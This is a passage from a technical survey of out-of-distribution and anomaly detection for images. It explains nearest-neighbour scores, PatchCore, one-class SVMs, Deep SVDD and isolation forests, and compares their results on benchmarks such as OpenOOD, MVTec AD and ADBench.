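Dividing by the length is essential because in-distribution images tend to produce longer feature vectors than OOD images, and long vectors can be far apart even when they point in similar directions. For example, two in-distribution vectors of length 10 at an angle of 60° are 10 apart. An OOD vector of length 4, at 70° to one of them, is only 9.4 away from it. Scaling all three to length 1 changes these distances to 1.00 and 1.15, so the OOD vector is correctly farther away.

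In their ImageNet experiment, Sun and colleagues missed 38.5% of OOD images with this normalisation and about 99% without it, both at a false-alarm rate of 5%. Flagging images at random would miss 95% at that rate, so the unnormalised distance did worse than chance.

In 2022 benchmarks with an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier, the nearest-neighbour distance missed an average of 29.2% of images across five OOD sets, compared with 37.9% for the Mahalanobis distance and 57.7% for the top class probability. The Mahalanobis distance missed fewer images on three of the five sets, including SVHN (9.2% against 28.0%), but it was less consistent than the neighbour distance and did very badly on the other two.

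Its advantage was larger on ImageNet, where it missed 54.7% of OOD images, compared with 87.4% for the Mahalanobis distance. Sun and colleagues attribute this to the Gaussian assumption being less realistic for 1,000 varied classes. Some of the gap may have been due to normalisation, which Müller and Hein later found also improves the Mahalanobis distance in most networks.

Better features helped more than the choice of score did. Sun and colleagues also trained networks with supervised contrastive learning, which explicitly places images of the same class close together. On CIFAR-10, this reduced the share of images that the neighbour distance missed from 29.2% to 11.1%. With the same features, a Mahalanobis-based method missed 16.5% and LOF missed 40.1%. LOF may have done poorly because contrastive training already makes the classes similarly compact, so its local correction has little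 to correct while the density ratios add noise.

Sun and colleagues also prove that thresholding r_k is equivalent to the best possible decision rule based on the estimated density. The proof assumes that OOD inputs are equally likely to fall anywhere outside the dense regions of the training data. The result depends largely on this assumption, which makes low density the only available evidence that an input is OOD. New classes of similar objects probably don't spread so evenly, and the method missed 38.8% of CIFAR-100 images even with contrastive CIFAR-10 features.

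### PatchCore and industrial inspection

In a factory, photographs of good parts are easy to collect, but nobody can photograph every possible defect in advance. A defect may also be a thin scratch that barely changes the features of the whole image. *Towards Total Recall in Industrial Anomaly Detection* (Roth, Pemula and colleagues, 2021) introduced PatchCore, which addresses this problem by searching for neighbours patch by patch.

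PatchCore uses a network trained on ImageNet without any further training on the parts. It works as follows:

1. It runs photographs of good parts through the network and reads the features from two middle layers. A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels gives a grid of 28 by 28 positions, or 784 patches.
2. It averages each position's features with those of the adjacent positions, so that small shifts in the picture matter less, and stores the results in a memory bank.
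3. It shrinks the bank by repeatedly choosing the patch that lies farthest from all the patches chosen so far.
4. For a new part, it finds the nearest stored patch for each of the 784 patches, and bases the part's score on the largest of these distances.

Middle layers suit the task because the last layers of an ImageNet network are specialised for recognising natural objects. Using the largest distance instead of the average means that a single damaged patch still produces a high score when the other 783 are ordinary. The distances can also be mapped to show where the defect is.

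Step 3 keeps rare but legitimate patches that random sampling tends to lose. Shrinking the bank to 1% of its original size hardly affected accuracy and reduced the time per image from 0.6 to 0.17 seconds.

PatchCore then adjusts the score in almost the opposite way to LOF. If the nearest stored patch is far from other stored patches, PatchCore raises the score, because resembling a rare patch is weaker evidence that the part is good. LOF lowers the score in sparse regions, on the assumption that they are legitimate loose clusters. The right correction depends on whether isolated training points are ordinary members of a varied class or oddities that got into the training set by chance.

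The main test was MVTec AD, a benchmark with 15 categories of products and materials, about 240 photographs of good examples per category for training, and 1,725 test images. PatchCore had an average AUROC of 0.991 when it kept a quarter of the bank and 0.990 when it kept 1%. Using three networks together and larger images raised the average to 0.996. PaDiM, an earlier method that computes a Mahalanobis distance separately for each position in the image, reached 0.953, or 0.979 with a network chosen to suit the problem.

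Roth and colleagues also report that PatchCore misclassified 42 of the 1,725 test images. They chose the threshold that best balanced missed defects against false alarms. Choosing it this way requires labelled defects, so a factory starting with only good parts should expect more errors. On a separate set of magnetic tiles, PatchCore's AUROC was 0.979, compared with 0.800 for an earlier nearest-neighbour method.

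With scores this close to 1, MVTec AD can no longer separate good methods from better ones. Most of its defects, such as scratches, burns and broken glass, are also ones that PatchCore is well suited to find. PatchCore compares each patch with stored patches from any position, so an image with two screws where there should be one may consist entirely of patches that resemble stored ones. The later benchmark MVTec LOCO AD includes such logical defects, in which every component looks normal but the arrangement or number is wrong. Later extensions of PatchCore include *Mahalanobis PatchCore* (2026), which takes covariance into account and is designed for streaming data.

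### Comparisons with other scores

In the experiments above, each method's developers chose which other methods to compare it with. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) tested nearly 40 methods under the same conditions, and tuned settings such as k on OOD images from classes that did not appear in the tests. The table shows the AUROC of five scores. ImageNet-200 is a 200-class subset of ImageNet, and ASH is a method that removes most of a network's activations before scoring the image.

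| Score | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | ImageNet-200, near | ImageNet-200, far | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top class probability | 0.880 | 0.907 | 0.833 | 0.901 | 0.760 | 0.852 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.842 | 0.897 | 0.619 | 0.747 | 0.554 | 0.743 |
| Relative Mahalanobis distance | 0.898 | 0.922 | 0.826 | 0.881 | 0.770 | 0.864 |
| k-th-neighbour distance | 0.906 | 0.930 | 0.816 | 0.932 | 0.711 | 0.902 |
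| ASH | 0.753 | 0.785 | 0.824 | 0.939 | 0.782 | 0.957 |

The neighbour distance ranked first of 20 scores for ordinary classifiers on CIFAR-10's near-OOD images, but 15th of 19 on ImageNet's, where even the top class probability beat it. It ranked seventh on ImageNet's far-OOD images. ASH had almost the reverse pattern, and Zhang and colleagues found no method that was best throughout. A likely reason for the drop on near-OOD images is that ImageNet's 1,000 classes fill the feature space more densely than CIFAR-10's ten, which leaves fewer gaps for new classes to fall into.

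Zhang and colleagues also tested detectors with blurred, redrawn or newly collected images of the known classes counted as in-distribution. For most detectors, the near-OOD AUROC on ImageNet fell by more than 10 percentage points. An image can be far from the training data because it shows a new object or because it is blurred, and a neighbour search cannot distinguish the two cases.

The two papers also differ on how slow the neighbour search is. Sun and colleagues measured 10.3 milliseconds per ImageNet image, compared with 7.0 for the classifier alone, and matched the classifier's speed by storing only 1% of the training images. Zhang and colleagues list the neighbour search among methods that can be orders of magnitude slower than simple scores. The speed probably depends heavily on the search software and the number of stored vectors. Storing features of the training images creates a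 privacy risk if those images are sensitive.

Zhang and colleagues put a simple classifier on top of features from DINOv2, a network trained on a large image collection without labels. The classifier detected OOD images better than a network trained on ImageNet labels in every comparison. However, the scores came from the classifier's outputs, so the experiment doesn't show how well neighbour distances work in DINOv2's feature space.

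More recently, Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, compared 22 scores while varying the network, the training method and the training data. The scores included NNGuide, which uses nearest neighbours to adjust the classifier's score, but not the plain k-th-neighbour distance. They used statistical tests to identify groups of scores that were indistinguishable from the best, rather than naming a single winner.

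NNGuide was often in the top group for convolutional networks trained from scratch, on both near-OOD and far-OOD images. For pre-trained vision transformers fine-tuned on the target classes, it was in the top group only for some near-OOD comparisons, and scores based on how well a few principal directions reconstruct the features were more competitive.

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier connect this difference to neural collapse, the tendency of a classifier's features to contract around their class means during training. The convolutional networks had collapsed much further than the transformers, and scores that rely on class means and boundaries did better in the more collapsed networks. This is a correlation, because they did not control the degree of collapse directly.

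One of their experiments supports the point about irrelevant dimensions. They kept only the directions in which the training features varied most and recomputed the scores. For convolutional networks, this improved NNGuide and two related scores in 70 to 80% of comparisons, and the Mahalanobis distance in 50 of 64 comparisons.

They also tried to predict which scores would work for a new network from eight measurements of its collapse, using no OOD images from that network. A predictor fitted to one convolutional architecture chose a shortlist of about eight scores for another. The best score on the shortlist closed 55 to 80% of the gap between the strongest single score and the best available result. This comparison favours the predictor because it sets the best of eight scores against one fixed choice, but the predictor's shortlist also beat random shortlists of the same size. For fine-tuned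 transformers and a collection of 47 ImageNet models, the predictor did no better than a random shortlist.

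## One-class support vector machines and Deep SVDD

One-class methods draw a boundary around the in-distribution data and flag any input that falls outside it. Distance and density scores measure how unusual an input is at every point of the space. A detector only has to decide whether to flag an input, so one-class methods don't estimate the density everywhere.

### The smallest region that holds the data

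The ideal boundary encloses a minimum-volume set, the smallest region that holds a given share of the probability. For a standard Gaussian in one dimension and a share of 95%, this is the interval from −1.96 to 1.96. In general, the set consists of all points whose density exceeds some cut-off, because swapping part of it for an equally large region of lower density would reduce the probability it holds. Flagging every input outside the 95% set gives a false-alarm rate of 5%.

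Finding this set should be easier than estimating the density, because it only requires knowing where the density crosses the cut-off. A density estimate can be wrong by a factor of ten deep inside the data without changing the set, as long as it stays above the cut-off.

The easier task does not solve the problem of the uniformly grey image from the earlier Gaussian example. For a standard Gaussian in 3,072 dimensions, the minimum-volume set containing 95% of the probability is a solid ball with a radius of about 56.6. This ball includes the centre, where the grey image lies, even though samples almost never fall there. Removing everything within 54 of the centre would lose about 2% of the probability but reduce the volume by less than one part in 10^62.

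### The one-class support vector machine

An ordinary support vector machine separates two labelled classes with a plane that leaves the widest possible margin. In *Estimating the Support of a High-Dimensional Distribution*, Schölkopf, Platt and colleagues (2001) extended the idea to unlabelled data by separating the training points from the origin.

The plane lies in a space defined by a kernel, the measure of similarity used in the two-sample test. A kernel k(x, y) equals the inner product of two vectors φ(x) and φ(y), where φ maps each input into a space that may have infinitely many dimensions. With a Gaussian kernel, every φ(x) has length 1 because k(x, x) = 1, and the angle between any two of these vectors is less than 90° because their similarity is positive. All inputs therefore land on one part of a sphere around the origin, with similar inputs close together. A plane can cut off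 the part where the training data are concentrated. In the original space, the same cut is a curved boundary, which may have several separate pieces.

The one-class support vector machine finds the plane by solving

minimise ½‖w‖² − ρ + (1/νn) Σ ξᵢ, subject to ⟨w, φ(xᵢ)⟩ ≥ ρ − ξᵢ and ξᵢ ≥ 0.

Here w is perpendicular to the plane, and the plane's distance from the origin is ρ/‖w‖. The first two terms push the plane away from the origin, towards the data. Each ξᵢ measures how far training point i falls short of the plane, and the third term penalises these shortfalls.

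At the solution, w is a weighted sum of the training vectors φ(xᵢ). The weights αᵢ lie between 0 and 1/(νn) and add up to 1. The detector flags a new input x if

Σ αᵢ k(xᵢ, x) < ρ,

so it needs only similarities and never has to compute φ. Training points strictly inside the boundary have a weight of zero, and the detector can discard them. The points that remain, on the boundary or outside it, are the support vectors.

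The user chooses ν between 0 and 1, which sets an upper limit on the fraction of training points outside the boundary and a lower limit on the fraction that are support vectors. The weights add up to 1, and every training point outside the boundary has the maximum weight, 1/(νn), so at most νn points can be outside. Because no weight can exceed this maximum, it takes at least νn support vectors to reach a total of 1. With 5,000 training images and ν = 0.1, at most 500 images are outside the boundary and at least 500 are support vectors.

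If ν = 1, every weight must be 1/n, so the sum is the average similarity to the whole training set. With a Gaussian kernel, this average is a density estimate up to a constant factor. Smaller values of ν let the method concentrate its weights on the points that determine the boundary.

### The smallest enclosing ball

Tax and Duin (2004), in *Support Vector Data Description*, use a ball instead of a plane. Their method, SVDD, looks for a centre c and a radius R that solve

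minimise R² + (1/νn) Σ ξᵢ, subject to ‖φ(xᵢ) − c‖² ≤ R² + ξᵢ and ξᵢ ≥ 0.

Without a kernel, φ(x) is just x, and a ball around long, thin data contains a lot of empty space. A kernel lets the boundary follow the data more closely. If the user has some known outliers, SVDD can use them to tighten the boundary.

The two methods coincide when k(x, x) is the same for every input. Expanding the squared distance to the centre gives

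‖φ(x) − c‖² = k(x, x) − 2⟨φ(x), c⟩ + ‖c‖².

If k(x, x) is constant, only ⟨φ(x), c⟩ varies between inputs, so thresholding the distance to c is equivalent to separating inputs with a hyperplane in feature space. The Gaussian kernel meets this condition, as does any other kernel that depends only on x − y. With the kernel (1 + xy)², k(x, x) grows with the size of x, and the one-class SVM and SVDD generally draw different boundaries.

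### Choosing the bandwidth without outliers

The user must also choose the Gaussian kernel's bandwidth γ, which is difficult in high dimensions because the distances between points vary so little. The table shows how γ affects the similarity of two samples from the standard Gaussian in 3,072 dimensions. Two such samples are nearly always about 78 apart.

| Bandwidth γ | Similarity of a typical pair | Range for nearly all pairs |
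|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 4 × 10⁻¹⁵ to 5 × 10⁻¹³ |
| 78 (median distance) | 0.61 | 0.58 to 0.63 |
| 1,000 | 0.997 | 0.9967 to 0.9972 |

With γ = 10, the kernel similarity between different training points is close to zero. All training points get the same weight and lie on the boundary, and the accepted region shrinks to little more than the points themselves. The guarantee about ν holds because no training point is outside, but the detector flags nearly every new in-distribution input. The parameter ν limits the share of training points left outside and does not by itself control the false-alarm rate.

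With γ = 1,000, all pairs of points have nearly the same similarity. The kernel is almost exactly 1 − ‖x − y‖²/2γ², so the weighted sum ranks inputs by their distance from a single central point, and the boundary is a ball in the input space. At the other extreme, a very narrow kernel ranks new inputs mainly by their distance to the nearest support vector, because the largest similarity dominates the sum. The bandwidth determines where the method falls between these two extremes.

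Novelty detection has no labelled outliers with which to choose the kernel bandwidth. *The Mean and Median Criterion for Automatic Kernel Bandwidth Selection* (2017) warns that a small bandwidth overfits and proposes a way to set the bandwidth automatically. But the best choice also depends on where the OOD inputs will fall, which no such rule can determine. A tight boundary suits OOD inputs that lie in gaps within the training data, while a loose one is enough for those far away and raises fewer false alarms.

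### Learning the features with Deep SVDD

Another weakness of a Gaussian kernel on pixels is that it relies on pixel distances, which often reflect background and colour more than the object shown. Ruff, Vandermeulen and colleagues (2018), in *Deep One-Class Classification*, replaced the kernel's fixed map with a neural network φ(x; W) with weights W. Their method, Deep SVDD, trains the network to map normal (in-distribution) images close to a fixed centre c.

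One version keeps the radius and the parameter ν:

minimise R² + (1/νn) Σ max{0, ‖φ(xᵢ; W) − c‖² − R²} + (λ/2) Σ ‖W^ℓ‖².

The last term adds up the squared weights of all layers and discourages large ones. A simpler version, One-Class Deep SVDD, drops the radius and pulls every training image towards the centre:

minimise (1/n) Σ ‖φ(xᵢ; W) − c‖² + (λ/2) Σ ‖W^ℓ‖².

Both versions score a new image by its squared distance from the centre, ‖φ(x; W) − c‖². The idea is that the network can map varied pictures of horses, for example, close to one point only by extracting what they have in common, and that pictures without those features will land farther away.

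Deep SVDD also handles large datasets better than kernel methods do. The computation kernel methods require grows at least with the square of the number of training images, and they have to store their support vectors. Deep SVDD trains on small batches of images and then needs only the network and the centre.

### The trivial solution

The distance terms in both objectives cannot be negative, so a network that maps every input exactly to c minimizes them. The radius is then zero and every image has the same score, so the scores cannot separate anomalies from normal images. Ruff and colleagues call this hypersphere collapse.

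A bias term can make Deep SVDD useless, even in a network as simple as φ(x) = wx + b. Suppose the centre is 1 and the normal inputs are 1 and 2. Setting w = 0 and b = 1 maps every number to 1, so the distance term is zero and all inputs get the same score. Without the bias, the best weight (ignoring the penalty on large weights) is 0.6, which maps the normal inputs to 0.6 and 1.2. Their scores, which are squared distances from the centre, are 0.16 and 0.04, while an input of −3 maps to −1.8 and scores 7.84.

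Ruff and colleagues prove that several features of a network make collapse possible, and derive three design rules from this:

- Fix the centre in advance, away from the output of a network whose weights are all zero. Such a network gives the same output for every image. If the centre is at that output, or if training can move it there, setting all weights to zero is optimal.
- Leave out bias terms. A layer with zero weights and a non-zero bias has a constant output, which the later layers can turn into c.
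- Avoid activation functions with a non-zero bound, such as the sigmoid, which approaches 1 for large inputs. A large weight can push it close to 1 for every image, and the next layer can then use that constant as a bias. The common ReLU function, which replaces negative values with zero, is safe in this respect.

Ruff and colleagues set the centre to the network's average output before training with the new objective. The centre depends on the initial weights rather than on any optimum, and *Interpretable Maximum Margin Deep Anomaly Detection* (2026) criticises both the centre and the radius as heuristic estimates.

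The rules exclude the known constructions but do not guarantee useful features. For example, in a fully connected network, a pixel with the same non-zero value in every training image could serve as a bias. More fundamentally, the objective rewards features that vary little among normal images but does not reward features for varying when the object changes, so a network could satisfy it by discarding the information needed to recognise an OOD image.

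*Simple and Effective Prevention of Mode Collapse in Deep One-Class Classification* (2020) argues that removing the network's bias terms to prevent collapse may lead to poorer features. It instead adds a second task, in which the network must sort the training images into randomly assigned classes. A network that maps all images to one point cannot do this. The method addresses collapse, but random classes do not encourage the network to learn features that separate cats from dogs. In their later review, Ruff and colleagues describe regularising against collapse as a recurring question for deep one-class methods.

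### One CIFAR-10 class against the other nine

To compare the methods, Ruff and colleagues treated each CIFAR-10 class in turn as normal and the other nine as anomalous. They trained each detector on the 5,000 training images of the normal class. The test set contained 1,000 normal and 9,000 anomalous images.

The kernel method used images reduced by principal component analysis to the directions that hold 95% of the variance. Deep SVDD used a small convolutional network with 128 outputs, initialized with the weights of an autoencoder trained on the same images. The table gives the AUROC of the kernel method and of One-Class Deep SVDD, averaged over ten runs.

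| Normal class | Kernel one-class SVM/SVDD | One-Class Deep SVDD |
|---|---|---|
| Airplane | 0.616 | 0.617 |
| Automobile | 0.638 | 0.659 |
| Bird | 0.500 | 0.508 |
| Cat | 0.559 | 0.591 |
| Deer | 0.660 | 0.609 |
| Dog | 0.624 | 0.657 |
| Frog | 0.747 | 0.677 |
| Horse | 0.626 | 0.673 |
| Ship | 0.749 | 0.759 |
| Truck | 0.759 | 0.731 |
| Average | 0.648 | 0.648 |

Deep SVDD did better on seven classes, but did enough worse on deer, frogs and trucks to cancel the gains. Both methods performed close to chance on birds. Ruff and colleagues examined the deer, frog and truck images that a density estimate ranked as most normal within each class. The truck images mostly had a street below and sky above, and the deer and frog images had similar overall colours. A detector can exploit such regularities in whole images without recognising a truck or a frog.

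The comparison slightly favours the kernel method, because Ruff and colleagues chose its bandwidth using 10% of the test images and their labels. Deep SVDD still had a higher average AUROC on MNIST, at 0.948 against 0.913. It was also better at detecting stop signs altered to fool a classifier, at 0.803 against 0.675, although that test included only 20 altered signs.

The same experiment gives little support for the idea that a boundary is easier to learn than a density. A kernel density estimate, with its bandwidth chosen by likelihood and without labels, had an average AUROC of 0.649 on CIFAR-10, no worse than either one-class method. It did worse than both on MNIST, at 0.869. AUROC may understate the advantage of one-class methods, since it measures the whole ranking and they are designed to learn a single boundary. But the similar averages on CIFAR-10 suggest that the features were the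 main obstacle there.

### Pretrained features

Deep SVDD has to learn its features from 5,000 images of one class, with no examples from outside that class. Later methods start with a network pretrained on a large, varied image collection, but the network can still collapse if it then continues to train only on normal images. *Constrained Adaptive Projection with Pretrained Features for Anomaly Detection* (2021), which also takes one CIFAR-10 class as normal, mentions the same all-zero solution.

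Park, Seo and Kim (2025), in *Generalist Multi-Class Anomaly Detection via Distillation to Two Heterogeneous Student Networks*, use a fixed, pretrained DINOv2 network as a teacher. They train a student network to reproduce the teacher's summary vectors for normal images. The student should match the teacher less well on an unfamiliar kind of image, and the mismatch contributes to the anomaly score. A second student reconstructs the teacher's features for small patches, which helps find local defects.

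A student with constant output cannot match a teacher whose vectors vary from image to image, so the collapse of Deep SVDD is no longer optimal. However, the student might learn to copy the teacher on every image, including OOD ones. Park and colleagues try to prevent this by training the first student to imitate only the summary vectors, not the features of every patch.

Park and colleagues' method reached an AUROC of 0.978 on CIFAR-10, compared with Deep SVDD's average of 0.648, but the two figures come from different tests. Deep SVDD was tested with a single normal class, while Park and colleagues used a multi-class setting, which they consider harder because one model has to cover several normal classes at once. They also report state-of-the-art accuracy in the single-class setting. With features like these, the original experiment is probably close to saturated. *When Does Unsupervised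 Learning Succeed or Fail?* (2026) still uses it, with ten runs per class, and adds a version based on the 20 broad categories of CIFAR-100.

As in the ImageNet-OOD experiments described earlier, much of the improvement may come from pretraining on images of the supposedly anomalous objects, because cats, ships and trucks are common in large image collections.

### What one class against the rest leaves untested

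The experiment pools nine anomalous classes, most of which differ greatly from the normal one. Suppose a detector trained on trucks separates them perfectly from eight of these classes but does no better than chance on automobiles, the only near-OOD class. Its AUROC would still be (8 + 0.5)/9, or 0.944.

The normal data are also unrealistically narrow, since a deployed classifier usually covers many classes and a new class can fall between them. In *Testing the Test*, Ascárate, Lebrat and colleagues (2026) reversed the experiment, treating nine classes as normal and one as anomalous, and tested the nearest-neighbour distance, the local outlier factor and the isolation forest. On CIFAR-10 pixels, the AUROC was below 0.5 in 43% of the combinations of detector and held-out class, so the held-out class often looked more normal than the nine known ones. Reversing the score would only have moved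 the failure to other classes.

To explain this, they measured how often an image's nearest neighbours belong to a different class. The share was 76% for CIFAR-10 pixels, where random labels would give about 90%, and 24% for FashionMNIST, where reversed rankings were rare. Ascárate and colleagues argue that even with a better detector, such a benchmark would not be good evidence of general OOD detection. Their argument is convincing for the representations they tested (pixels and variational autoencoder codes), but less so for pretrained features, which may separate the classes well enough to remove most of the overlap.

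All ten classes come from the same dataset, so the experiment doesn't test detection of blur, a new camera or an entirely different kind of picture. AUROC also measures only how well a detector ranks images, not how well it places the boundary that these methods were designed to find. A detector with a perfect AUROC can still flag far more than 10% of new normal images at ν = 0.1 if its boundary is too tight.

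## The isolation forest and benchmarks of many detectors

Fei Tony Liu, Kai Ming Ting and Zhi-Hua Zhou introduced the isolation forest in 2008. It cuts up the data at random and scores a point by how few cuts separate it from all the others, without measuring distances, estimating a density or drawing a boundary. An anomaly usually has wide gaps around it, and a random cut is more likely to land in a wide gap than a narrow one.

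### Scoring a point by random cuts

A forest usually has 100 trees, each built from its own random subsample of 256 training points. The algorithm picks a coordinate at random and cuts the subsample in two at a random value between that coordinate's minimum and maximum. It cuts each part the same way until every point is alone or the tree is eight cuts deep. To score a new input, the algorithm follows it down each tree and counts the cuts.

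*Revisiting randomized choices in isolation forests* (2021) explains why the trees can stop early. Only points that separate sooner than average can be outliers, so fully isolating the rest is unnecessary. If an input is still grouped with several training points when a tree stops, the algorithm adds an estimate of the cuts still needed to the number already made.

For the numbers 0, 1, 2, 3 and 10, an isolation forest places the first cut uniformly at random between 0 and 10, so it isolates the 10 in 70% of trees. On average, it takes 1.34 cuts to isolate the 10 and 3.38 to isolate the 2.

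The score converts the average path length E[h(x)] to a scale from 0 to 1:

s(x) = 2^(−E[h(x)]/c(n)), with c(n) = 2H(n − 1) − 2(n − 1)/n,

where n is the size of the subsample and H(m) = 1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/m. The normaliser c(n) is the average length of a failed search in a binary search tree, which *Hybrid Isolation Forest* (2017) gives as the origin of the score. An input with an average path scores 0.5, and shorter paths score higher. In the example, c(5) is 2.57, so the 10 scores 0.70 and the 2 scores 0.40. For a subsample of 256, c is about 10.2, and a mean path of 6 gives a score of 0.67.

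Small subsamples make the method fast and help when the training data contain a cluster of outliers. If 500 of 50,000 training points are near-identical outliers, each has a small nearest-neighbour distance. A random subsample of 256 points contains only two or three of them on average, so a few cuts are enough to separate them.

*Machine Learning in Astronomy* (2019) describes a comparison in which the isolation forest found the most obvious outliers in astronomical data but missed the subtle ones, which tend to interest astronomers more. Later work matched the performance of a competing method by tuning the range of the isolation forest's cuts, for example by placing them between the 10th and 90th percentiles instead of the minimum and maximum.

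### Why single pixels are a poor place to cut

Each tree applies at most eight cuts to an image, so the image's path depends on at most eight of its 3,072 pixel values. With 100 trees, the score uses at most 800 values, about a quarter of the image. The forest would therefore usually miss the input from the Mahalanobis example, which is ordinary except for a shift of five standard deviations in one coordinate. The chance that any of the 100 trees cuts that coordinate on the input's path is at most 23%.

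The pixels that the trees do use carry little information about content, since a bright pixel in the top corner could belong to the sky, a wall or a white horse. The uniformly grey image from the earlier Gaussian example again looks the most normal, because its values fall on the side with more data at nearly every cut.

Isolation forests have even more trouble with unusual combinations of pixels. In the example of two strongly correlated pixels, the strange input had one bright pixel and one dark one, and neither value was unusual by itself. A tree can isolate this input quickly if it splits on both pixels, but with 3,072 coordinates to choose from, the chance that a path includes a particular pair is about one in 170,000.

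An oblique cut uses a weighted sum of several coordinates, so a single cut on the difference between the two pixels would isolate that input. But a random weighted sum of all 3,072 pixels dilutes a local change, so the shift of five standard deviations in one coordinate would typically move the sum by only 0.09 standard deviations. Oblique cuts are also flat, and *Deep Isolation Forest for Anomaly Detection* (2022) points out that both they and single-coordinate cuts deal poorly with anomalies that no linear cut can isolate.

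Applying the cuts to a neural network's outputs addresses this, because a flat cut in output space can be a curved surface in pixel space. Each output can also respond to a pattern across much of the image, so a cut on one output can depend on what the image shows.

### ADBench

*ADBench* (Han, Hu and colleagues, 2022) tested 30 detectors on 57 datasets to find out whether any was reliably best. Fourteen were unsupervised, meaning they used no labels. These included the isolation forest, the k-th-neighbour distance, the local outlier factor (LOF), the one-class support vector machine and Deep SVDD. The other 16 used labelled anomalies. All ran with default settings. The training data contained anomalies, so this was outlier detection rather than novelty detection.

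Most of the datasets were tables of measurements from fields such as medicine and finance. For five image collections, Han and colleagues extracted 512 features from each image with ResNet18, a network trained on ImageNet, using the layer just before its output layer. For CIFAR-10, FashionMNIST and SVHN, they treated each class in turn as normal and added images of the other classes until these made up 5% of the data. In MNIST-C the anomalies were corrupted digits, and in MVTec AD they were manufacturing defects.

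The table gives the AUROC of five unsupervised detectors. Cluster-based LOF clusters the data and scores each point by its distances to the clusters. The PCA detector scores each point by the error left after reconstructing it from a few principal components.

| Image set | Isolation forest | k-th-neighbour distance | LOF | Cluster-based LOF | PCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.613 | 0.648 | 0.686 | 0.642 | 0.639 |
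| FashionMNIST | 0.849 | 0.866 | 0.676 | 0.882 | 0.861 |
| MNIST-C | 0.737 | 0.813 | 0.683 | 0.809 | 0.738 |
| MVTec AD | 0.732 | 0.730 | 0.742 | 0.760 | 0.724 |
| SVHN | 0.586 | 0.626 | 0.645 | 0.603 | 0.605 |

LOF did best on CIFAR-10 and SVHN but worst on FashionMNIST and MNIST-C. The isolation forest was never the best of the five. Across all 57 datasets, no unsupervised detector was statistically better than the others. Cluster-based LOF had the highest average AUROC, and Deep SVDD did worse than much simpler methods. Han and colleagues suggest that deep detectors are hard to train and tune without labels.

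The choice of features can matter more than the choice of detector. On MVTec AD, the five detectors' scores differ by less than 0.04, and all are far below PatchCore's 0.99. PatchCore benefited from clean training data, but most of the gap probably comes from its patch features, which preserve local detail that is lost when the whole image is averaged into a single vector.

### Which assumption suits which anomaly

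Han and colleagues also simulated four types of anomaly to see when each detector works. They fitted models to the normal data in 47 of the datasets, leaving out the image and text collections they had added, and altered the models to generate anomalies.

| Type | How the anomalies differed from normal data | Best unsupervised detector |
|---|---|---|
| Local | Same clusters, with five times the covariance | LOF |
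| Global | Spread evenly over slightly more than each feature's full range | k-th-neighbour distance |
| Dependency | Each feature distributed as usual, but independent of the others | k-th-neighbour distance |
| Clustered | Grouped around a mean five times the normal one | One-class support vector machine |

Local anomalies lie only slightly outside a cluster, so it helps to compare their density with that of their neighbours. Global anomalies are usually far from everything, so distance alone is enough to find them. Dependency anomalies have ordinary values in unusual combinations. A detector that handles each feature separately cannot find them, for the same reason that KS tests on individual features cannot detect a change in correlation.

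LOF misses clustered anomalies because they are one another's neighbours, so their local density looks normal. The one-class support vector machine compares a point with a weighted sum over the whole training set, to which a small cluster presumably contributes little.

These results follow partly from the design of the simulations, which define anomalies the same way the detectors do. They still show how much it helps to know the type of anomaly in advance. On local anomalies, LOF beat nearly every method that had access to labels, even when half the anomalies in the training data were labelled. On the original datasets, where the types are mixed and unknown, most semi-supervised methods beat the best unsupervised one with only 1% of the anomalies labelled.

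Far-OOD images probably behave more like global anomalies, and near-OOD images more like local ones. This might explain why LOF did well on CIFAR-10, where the anomalies are photographs of other everyday objects. But a developer usually can't know in advance which kind of OOD image will appear.

Unsupervised detectors also perform worse when anomalies are repeated. When Han and colleagues copied each anomaly up to six times, the median AUROC of these detectors fell by 16%, while methods that used labels were barely affected. An OOD detector trained on clean data avoids this problem.

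### Tuning on one OOD set and testing on another

Many papers on image detectors choose the threshold and other settings using images from the same OOD set they test on. In *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors*, Shafaei, Schmidt and Little (2018) measured how much this inflates the results. Their protocol, OD-test, trains a detector on the in-distribution set, tunes its settings on one OOD set, and tests it on another.

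They repeated this for 308 combinations of datasets, from MNIST to STL10, whose colour photographs have 27,648 pixel values each. Half of the test images were OOD, so guessing would give an accuracy of 50%.

The drop was largest for an ordinary classifier trained to separate in-distribution images from one OOD set. It was almost perfect on new images from those two sets, but its average accuracy on a different OOD set was 68%. The classifier had learned what distinguished the two training sets, which helped little with images from other sources. In general, the more freedom a method had to fit the tuning set, the more the usual two-dataset test overstated its accuracy.

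Even the simpler scores averaged only about 60% to 78% accuracy on larger or more varied images. ODIN was the best of them. The distance to the nearest neighbours in pixel space matched or beat the other methods on the small greyscale images, but was little better than guessing on the high-dimensional ones. More accurate image classifiers were not better at detection on average.

The accuracies depend on networks from 2018 and are out of date, but the problem with tuning remains. The Mahalanobis method of Lee and colleagues also detected far fewer SVHN images when it was not tuned on them. The separate tuning classes in OpenOOD v1.5 reduce the problem, although the tuning images may still resemble the test images more than they resemble the images a deployed model would receive.

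Accuracy in OD-test also depends on the threshold, so it can fall even if the detector still ranks the images well. This makes accuracy a harsher measure than AUROC, but a deployed detector needs a threshold too.

### Choosing a detector without labelled outliers

A developer who has only in-distribution images can measure a detector's false-alarm rate but not its power, and so has no direct way to compare detectors or choose settings such as k.

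Poor settings can make a detector fail badly. Han and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.034 for the k-th-neighbour distance on http, a dataset of web traffic, meaning that almost every anomaly looked more normal than the normal data. Fu and Fan (2025), in *UniOD*, got 0.996 with the same distance on the same dataset, after choosing its settings on other, labelled datasets. The two experiments used random subsets with roughly 39 and 23 anomalies, respectively. The anomalies probably form a tight cluster, in which case the distance can only work if k is larger than the number of anomalies in the training data.

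Several methods are designed to automate the choice of a detector or its settings. MetaOD predicts which detector will do well on a new dataset from the past performance of many detectors on labelled datasets. ROBOD combines models with different settings instead of choosing one, and PyOD 2 uses a large language model to recommend a detector. In Fu and Fan's experiments, MetaOD did no better than a well-tuned simple detector, the k-th-neighbour distance. MetaOD had an average AUROC of 0.755 on one group of 15 datasets and 0.733 on another, while the k-th-neighbour distance, tuned each time on the other group, reached 0.760 and 0.785.

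### Universal and pretrained detectors

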